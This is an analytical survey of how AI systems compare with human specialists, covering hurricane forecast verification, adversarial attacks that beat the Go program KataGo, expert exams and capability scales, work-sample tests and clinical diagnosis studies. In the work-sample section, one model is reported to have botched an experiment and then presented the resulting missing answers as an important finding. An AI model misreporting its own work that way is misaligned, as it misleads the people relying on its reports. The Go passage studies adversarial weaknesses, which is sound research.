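The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast for every active storm in its region every six hours. After the season, its staff reconstruct each storm's path and wind speeds from all available data and compare every forecast with the reconstruction. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. Intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual maximum wind speeds.

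In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compare the NHC's official forecasts with more than a dozen computer models on identical sets of forecasts. The results are for 2025, the first season in which the NHC used AI models in its operations. The table shows average errors for the NHC and Google DeepMind's model, in nautical miles (about 1.85 km each) for track and in knots for intensity.

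| Average error, 2025 season | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track: NHC | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic track: DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track: NHC | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific track: DeepMind | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity: NHC | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic intensity: DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
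| Eastern Pacific intensity: NHC | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity: DeepMind | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model mostly forecast storm tracks more accurately than the National Hurricane Center (NHC). Cangialosi and colleagues call its advantage in the Atlantic slight, but its average error three days ahead was 18% smaller than the NHC's. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day error was 22% smaller, even though the NHC's track forecasts there were the most accurate on record at most lead times. The two forecast intensity about equally well in the Atlantic, but the human forecasters were clearly better in the eastern Pacific.

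The official forecasters could consult AI models while they worked, although some models' forecasts did not always arrive in time. The table therefore probably understates DeepMind's lead over specialists working without AI. However, picking the best of a dozen models after the season partly rewards luck, which can exaggerate the lead. In June 2025 forecasters had no way to know which model to follow. The samples also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. The five-day Atlantic figures rest on 59 forecasts, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm.

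The second season, 2026, is a better test because by then everyone knew which model to watch. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, and its intensity errors were again about the same. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, an NHC program that combines several models and corrects for their past errors. Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's model was still ahead on track in mid-October. The Atlantic contributed little to these results. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms there all year and only one hurricane,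 Isaias.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) compares predictions for the storm Isaias. Conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Three days ahead, DeepMind's forecast of the landfall time was accurate to within a few hours, while the main European and American physics-based systems predicted landfall a day or more too late. A single storm can't establish which model is better, but an error of that size could leave people without enough time to evacuate.

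Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) claims that its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It tested them against other computer models on storms from 2023 and 2024, so the result doesn't imply a one-day lead over the National Hurricane Center's forecasters.

Raw errors can also give the wrong impression when the storms themselves change. To allow for this, the NHC calculates skill:

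skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple formula that uses the storm's recent behaviour and what past storms have typically done. Measured against it, the NHC forecasters' skill at predicting the intensity of Atlantic storms three days ahead rose from 43% in 2020–2024 to 50% in 2025. Their average error increased from 10.9 to 15.8 knots, but the baseline's error increased more, from 19.2 to 31.6 knots, because the storms of 2025 were much harder to predict.

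#### Why track and intensity differ

Large-scale air currents steer a hurricane, while its strength depends on processes close to its core. Forecasters therefore used to rely on coarse global models for track and detailed regional ones for intensity. DeepMind's model predicts both. DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms, and also uses it to forecast everyday weather. Training on a wider range of data seems to have helped with the specialised task of forecasting hurricanes.

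The model divides the atmosphere into squares 28 km across, which experts had thought far too coarse for predicting intensity. DeepMind calls the reason for the model's accuracy an open research question. The model may depend on regularities that nobody has yet identified, but forecasters can still use them because they can check its predictions against the outcome.

A model that forecasts a hurricane's track well may still forecast its intensity poorly. In 2025, the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also had smaller track errors than the NHC, but it had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms.

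#### Rapid intensification and record extremes

The most dangerous forecasting failures involve rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) scored Atlantic forecasts of these events by dividing the number of correct warnings by the number of times rapid intensification was forecast, happened or both. The score penalises misses and false alarms equally. The official forecasts scored higher than every model's, including DeepMind's.

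Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, was the most important case. Almost three days before landfall, the NHC warned that Melissa would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest category. It had never before predicted Category 5 for a storm that was still so weak. The NHC's intensity forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time. NOAA, its parent agency, judged DeepMind's track forecasts to be comparable to the official ones or slightly better.

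The NHC's specialists beat each model partly because they could consult all of them, including the AI systems. DeepMind says its model helped the NHC by predicting Melissa's rapid intensification. Cangialosi and colleagues agree that AI systems, along with better regional models, gave forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive forecasts.

Forecasters also use information that a model may not have. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure (eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026)). Brown also said that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists have to decide which ones best fit a given storm. As an NHC official, Brown has reason to stress the value of specialists, but the records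 show that official forecasts are steadier than those of most models.

The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials who must order an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller on average than the NHC's, but its forecasts jumped around while the NHC's moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the eventual track faster. People still have to decide whether average error, though objective, is the right measure of a forecast.

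Record-breaking weather is even harder for a system that learns from the past. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and two other researchers compared AI weather models with the European Centre's main physics-based model on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The physics-based model had smaller errors on these events at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors were larger the further an event exceeded the old record.

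The AI models in that comparison, such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, are older than DeepMind's current hurricane model, and the comparison did not include human forecasters. The weakness is still what one would expect, because the laws of physics apply to a temperature nobody has ever recorded, while a model trained on past weather has to extrapolate. Melissa's intensity was extreme too, but the training data contained other Category 5 hurricanes.

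### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo came after an unexpected move led the program to misjudge the position for several turns. Wang and colleagues set out to find such weaknesses systematically in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run this network on any position but did not look at its internal parameters. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very little, they started it against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

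A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it depended on the exact scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained another adversary against the protected version.

The second adversary exploits a much more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time, so it loses the whole ring and usually the game.

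A program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won over 97% of games against it when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which it plays well beyond the best humans. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. With 10 million simulations a move, KataGo still lost 72% of games. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn the strategy and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

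The adversary isn't a strong Go player, and even amateurs can beat it. Ratings can't represent these results. By Elo's formula, a 97% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it, and amateurs who beat the adversary would rank higher still. Yet KataGo defeats professionals who would easily beat those amateurs.

#### Three defences that failed

An amateur can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation, so it seemed KataGo should be able to as well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

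KataGo's developer had already tried the most direct fix, starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions that contained the trap. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new KataGo, and its win rate rose from zero to 92% with only a slight variation on the old strategy. They also discovered an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games against a version playing at superhuman strength, although it won less often when KataGo searched more.

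Tseng and colleagues next repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times, hoping that KataGo would run out of weaknesses. Each new version learned to beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against. They then trained an adversary that had played no part in the earlier rounds, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 simulations a move, but was less effective when the defender searched more deeply. Another adversary, the last in the nine-round series, still won 42% of games when the defender ran 65,536 simulations a move.

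The third defence changed the design of the neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining small neighbouring patches, and this might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program that instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

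The one cause they still suspect is self-play. A program that practises only against copies of itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never encounter the positions that would expose them. Human opponents vary more than copies do. If this explanation is right, training against more varied opponents should help. The nine rounds of training may have added too little variety, since all nine adversaries used some form of the ring attack.

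#### What the attacks imply about strength

The attacks on KataGo don't invalidate its results against professionals. A rating summarises how a player does against its usual opponents, in the positions those games usually reach. Suppose that a fatal position comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. Even if the program loses every such game, its average score falls by at most 0.0001, far too little to show up in its rating. An opponent who knows how to produce the position can make the same program face it in almost every game.

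A high rating is poor evidence that a system plays soundly in positions unlike those in its training and testing. KataGo had played an enormous number of games before anyone noticed its weakness in such positions. Extra search doesn't reliably fix this weakness, because the search uses the same network to identify dangerous positions.

It is less clear that human specialists would do better against the same kind of attack. The adversary played a vast number of games against an opponent that never changed, and it could look up that opponent's likely reply to any position. Nobody can do this to a human champion, who would notice after a few losses and adapt. People may have comparable blind spots that no one has been able to search for. The ring attack does show that KataGo's weaknesses differ from those of humans, since KataGo fails in positions that beginners can learn to handle.

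If the climate and the mix of storms stay similar, a weather model's average error over several seasons is a fair guide to its error next season, because nobody chooses the weather to exploit the model's weaknesses. In settings where someone profits from a system's mistakes, such as fraud detection or computer security, average performance on past cases is a much weaker guide to how the system will do once people start looking for its weaknesses.

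## Examinations and work samples scored against specialists

Most professions have no outcome like a final score or a storm track to show who was right. In these fields, the two main ways to compare AI systems with specialists are to set an examination with an answer key or to assign a piece of real work and have people grade it. Specialists decide what counts as a good answer in both cases, and other specialists' scores usually serve as the benchmark.

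### How a specialist examination is built

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people can't easily answer with a search engine. Rein and colleagues hired people who had or were pursuing PhDs to write the questions. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, and so did three skilled people from other fields, who could use the web. The best questions were the ones the experts got right and the outsiders got wrong.

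GPQA Diamond contains the 198 questions that met this standard most clearly, and AI companies usually report scores on this version. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has compiled human test scores, lists two expert baselines for Diamond. Experts who helped build the test scored 81.2%. PhD-level experts whom OpenAI later recruited scored 69.7%.

The way Rein and colleagues chose the questions probably explains part of the gap. Suppose every expert has a 70% chance of answering any question in a large pool. If an examiner keeps only the questions that one expert got right, that expert scores 100% on what remains, but a new expert still scores 70%. The filter for Diamond was looser, but it favoured the original experts in the same way. It also lowered the scores of the outsiders, who got 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

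Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives a third figure, 65%, for the expert score on Diamond. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports the same score for GPQA as a whole, so the figure probably belongs to that larger, less selective set of questions.

The choice of baseline has determined whether a model outperformed human experts at least once. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its o1 model had surpassed human experts on Diamond, with a score of about 77%. The model had beaten the experts OpenAI recruited, but not the original group. The choice matters less now, because in late 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2, well above every published baseline.

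A score of 92% is good evidence that a model answers such questions more accurately than a typical expert. It can't show that the model's answers go beyond what specialists know, because a specialist wrote every answer in the key.

### Harder examinations

As models approached top scores on older tests, examiners looked for harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, which guaranteed that early scores would be low (University of Sydney, 2026). In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8% (Phan et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

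Scores have risen quickly since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this set in independent testing.

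The rise from 8% to 74% is partly due to the organisers removing questions that models could already answer, which lowered the first score and made the improvement look larger. The later successes are still real, since nobody chose the questions to suit the later models.

No individual is a sensible baseline for an exam that covers dozens of subjects, since a historian, for example, would fail nearly all the physics. A model with a high total score could still be weaker than the specialists in every subject. To measure depth, an examiner has to give specialists questions from their own field.

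*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with virologists on practical laboratory knowledge. Each virologist answered questions in their own speciality and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8%. The model outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given.

This is stronger evidence of depth than a high total on a mixed exam, because it compares the model with specialists in their own areas of expertise. The low human average also shows that knowledge is spread unevenly among specialists in a field. An expert wrote each answer, yet the typical virologist missed more than three-quarters of the questions. The model did much better than the typical virologist but fell far short of virologists' collective knowledge.

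### People on a capability scale

Different exams have different baselines, so it is hard to combine their results. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, devised a method called the Rosetta Stone to put models and tests on one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and chooses these numbers to fit the scores that models have actually achieved. The expected score is

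1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 2, a model one unit above the test's difficulty should score about 88%. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the method in 2026 by treating groups of people as if they were models. The table shows its main results and the scores they are based on.

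| Group | Capability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Three tests of general knowledge and school science |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Four tests, including GPQA Diamond for people from other fields |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | Two GPQA Diamond baselines and an estimate for MMLU |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | Teams' joint score on hard mathematics, and an agreement rate among finance experts |
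| Top performers | 4.53 | One mathematician and one player of a geography game |

On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, matches the domain experts at 2.54. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, falls between the experts and the committees at 2.81.

The group labels are too broad for the two to four scores behind each one. The "domain experts" scores come from people with scientific PhDs who took GPQA and from the MMLU paper's estimate of how experts would score on its test. One of the two figures for committees is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, not an exam score. The mathematician's 90% came from a whole test of competition problems, but the Lab entered it as a score on the hardest level.

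By 2025 several models had passed 90% on that hardest level, so the top performers' lead over GPT-5 probably comes mainly from the geography game, in which players guess where a photograph was taken. Reaching 4.53 wouldn't show that a model had overtaken the best chemists or lawyers.

The scale also assumes that people and models find the same tests difficult. When the Lab included all 38 tests, average humans ranked above domain experts, because the average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests that models find hard. The Lab dropped eight such tests from its main analysis and says that a single scale is only an approximation.

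The Lab extended a straight line through the scores of the best models and forecast that models would reach the top performers' level by October 2027. Its 95% range, from May 2027 to March 2028, is implausibly narrow because the target rests on the scores of two people.

Models released since then make the date look too late, if anything. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a closely related method. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. But the index and the Lab's scale use different units, and without a conversion between them it is unclear whether a model has already passed 4.53.

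A combined score can also hide the differences that matter most to someone who needs depth in one domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164.

### From questions to work

The Lab said it had measured accuracy on closed-ended questions, not the ability to replace anyone, after a reader of its results objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. Epoch AI has tried to measure something closer to a job by giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles.

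In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 such tasks, and its staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

Some of the failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Examinations rarely expose this sort of mistake because the examiner has already designed the problem.

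*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, from November. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did match a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to review their own work would not have solved the problem.

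The failure on every task is less serious than it sounds. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop each task once a model masters it, models will always fail the ones that remain. The standard is also high, since many employees' first drafts need revision too.

The Remote Labor Index compares AI systems with specialists more directly, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI system's result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index was first released.

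A success rate of 16% on projects is compatible with a score of 82% on a checklist, because people who pay for work usually need the whole project. If a project has ten essential requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time.

The threshold for success also matters, because someone who hires a specialist may be paying for work that is better than usable. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7, meaning usable without edits, on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%, however much time they had.

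#### Long tasks and the choice of problem

An examination question might take a specialist half an hour, while a project can take months. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks from the 2025 Stanford AI Index. With two hours each, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Current agents can work productively for much longer than those tested.

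METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under that model, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

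Baselines for long tasks are also expensive. If five specialists each spend 100 hours on one problem, the researchers must pay for 500 hours of skilled work to get results for that problem alone. Partly for this reason, longer tasks tend to have fewer and weaker human comparisons.

Specialists also decide which problems deserve their time. In an examination, someone else has chosen the question, made sure it has an answer and removed irrelevant material. Models have settled important open problems in mathematics, but usually after people had identified them as important. A test of research ability would have to grade the choice of question as well as the answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports early results from one test of AI research, and they suggest that models can't yet do the whole job.

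### Consistency on easy questions

Even demanding work contains many simple steps, such as reading a chart or counting objects, and failing one of them can spoil the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models can do such steps every time. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change, for example, the names or layout.

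Each model answered every question six times. The main score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of the four questions in a family four times. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right is 96% accurate, but its score for that family is only 33%. If four of the six attempts at the question it missed once are picked at random, there is a one-in-three chance that all four are correct.

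The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models scored higher because their errors cluster on particular questions.

These clusters can be hard to predict. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. They gave only 11 wrong answers across the other three questions. Someone who had checked a model on those three would have had little reason to expect it to fail the fourth. A second model would often have made the same mistake, an example of correlated errors.

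About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only three on visual ones.

The results don't show that people are more consistent than models. Four people tried each original question once, and none had to answer 16 times. On the questions that survived checking, they were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try accuracy. That figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved. A person with a 90.8% chance on each question would get all four in a family right about 68% of the time.

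Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in their test panel had failed. The 86% therefore does not estimate reliability in everyday use, which includes easy questions that mostly give models less trouble.

The exam gives good evidence that people and models make different mistakes. On a larger set of candidate questions, people scored lowest on mathematics and reasoning (about 76% to 77%) and highest on vision (84%). Models showed the opposite order on the final questions, from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. A specialist who checks a model's work may catch its misreadings of a figure quite easily, even if they can't follow its calculations.

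### Weak baselines

Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that most published comparisons between people and AI rely on human scores that researchers collected or documented inadequately. They propose a checklist for improving both practices. The Policy Lab had the same difficulty when it assembled its scale. Studies may use thousands of casual online workers or a handful of experts, and may differ in pay, time limits and tools.

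How a study pays, equips and selects its experts can change the result. Unpaid experts may not try very hard. In one well-known test of AI diagnosis, doctors couldn't use a search engine or ask a colleague, though they can normally do both at work. Someone recruited as an expert may also have a PhD in the right subject but never have worked on the topic of the question.

A model can outscore the average specialist without being superhuman. If ten specialists average 70%, the best of them might score 85%, which would beat a model that scores 80%. But the top score on a single test is partly due to luck, so a fair test would identify strong specialists in advance or retest the top scorers on new questions.

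### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in the answer key. If each of those answers is wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score 93.5%. A model that scored 95% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it had seen the questions and answers during training.

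Errors can be common even in carefully built tests. A 2026 audit of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. A flawed test may still show which of two models is better, because both lose marks on the same bad questions. It is much less useful for deciding whether either model has passed a human baseline, especially if the people took a different version of the test.

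When a strong model disagrees with the answer key, examiners can ask several specialists to judge the two answers without knowing which is which. This works best for questions with short answers and clear reasons. Work samples are harder to score because specialists may not agree on what is good. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experienced professionals compare AI work with human work in 44 occupations. According to Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI, GDPval's human graders agreed on which piece was better only 70% of the time.

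Disagreement this large between graders limits how high a system can score. Suppose one piece of work in each pair really is better, and graders make independent mistakes at the same rate. If two graders agree 70% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time, so a system that did better work than the professional on every task would win only about 82% of the comparisons.

Adding graders doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, as the commentators on AlphaGo's Move 37 did. The result of the game showed that they were wrong, and an examiner can sometimes check answers in a similar way by running the code, carrying out the experiment or waiting to see whether the forecast comes true. When no such check is possible, graders may give the same mark to a model that has surpassed them and a model that is wrong in an unfamiliar way.

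## Clinical studies comparing AI with doctors

A biopsy or the later course of an illness can often show which diagnosis was right, so researchers don't have to rely entirely on graders' opinions. Making a study resemble actual patient care is harder. In the simplest studies, doctors and AI systems solve old cases on a screen. Researchers running the most demanding studies randomly assign thousands of people to care with or without AI, then track who falls ill.

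### Simulated cases

Most tests of AI diagnosis present a patient's history, examination and test results all at once, but a doctor with a new patient has to work out what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft researchers built the SDBench benchmark to test this part of the job. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and *Science* published a peer-reviewed version in October 2026.

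SDBench uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published to teach doctors. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The participant, a doctor or an AI system, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. If the participant orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the participant was on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

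Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The benchmark also totals the cost, counting $300 for each visit plus the price of each test ordered, taken from an American health system's price list.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" ranks the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases. "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would add little, and "Dr. Checklist" looks for inconsistencies and invalid test names. The panel then agrees on the next step.

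A test is worth ordering if its results are likely to differ between the diagnoses being considered. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having disease A and a 40% chance of having disease B, and a blood test is positive in 90% of patients with A but only 10% of those with B. A positive result raises the probability of A to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%, while a negative one lowers it to about 14%. A scan that looks abnormal in 80% of patients with either disease leaves the probabilities unchanged.

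DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells one case from the published study. The patient had weak legs and bleeding gums, and for months had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, pursued nerve disorders through a series of tests and gave a vague explanation with several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

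The table shows the main results on the journal's cases.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the general-purpose model, which fits the earlier finding that such models can beat dedicated clinical tools on test questions. The panel adds about four percentage points to accuracy and cuts GPT-5's testing costs by about a third. Without a spending limit, MAI-DxO's testing still costs more than the doctors' did.

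In one case from the 2025 version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

#### Who the doctors were

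The 2025 version used 21 American and British doctors as the human baseline. They had a median of 12 years' experience; 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, AI models or other online sources, partly because the original cases are on the internet. The doctors got 20% of the cases right, and the best of them got 41%. MAI-DxO got 80% in one configuration, which Microsoft reported as four times the doctors' accuracy.

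The published study also tested doctors who could consult references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with them. References closed about a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) accordingly makes the more modest claim that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

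Even the doctors with references couldn't send the patient to a specialist, which is the most important aid a generalist has. The diagnoses range from common conditions, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, to rarities, such as a tumour that lowers a newborn's blood sugar, and no generalist would expect to settle all of them alone. A haematologist should do much better than a family doctor on the blood disorders, but the study didn't measure how much better. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital.

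The result is strong evidence that one system can combine a generalist's breadth with a good deal of specialist depth. It doesn't show that MAI-DxO is superhuman in any speciality. The correct answers came from the original hospital teams, so even a perfect score would only match those teams, though perhaps much faster and more cheaply.

The journal's cases include no one who is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so researchers can't use them to measure how often the system would raise a false alarm. Suppose a rare disease affects one patient in 1,000 and a system wrongly diagnoses it in 2% of patients who don't have it. The system would produce about 20 false alarms for every true case, and some of the misdiagnosed patients would have risky tests.

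The published study partly addresses this with 325 more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%, a smaller but still large gap. These were simulations too, and the researchers did not measure any patient's treatment or recovery.

### Written cases and emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors in six experiments. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of real emergency patients.

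Given the information up front for 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list 78% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. Any memory of these cases from training probably explains little of the result, because the model's accuracy was 80% on cases published before its training data ended and 74% on later ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

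In another experiment, the model and doctors decided what to do next for five patients. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. On six older diagnostic cases that had never been publicly released, the median scores were 97% for the model and 74% for the doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Six cases are very few, even though 50 doctors answered them. Adding more doctors gives a better estimate of how doctors do on those six patients, but does little to predict how the model would do on a seventh. Several of the study's impressive comparisons with "hundreds of physicians" use samples of cases this small.

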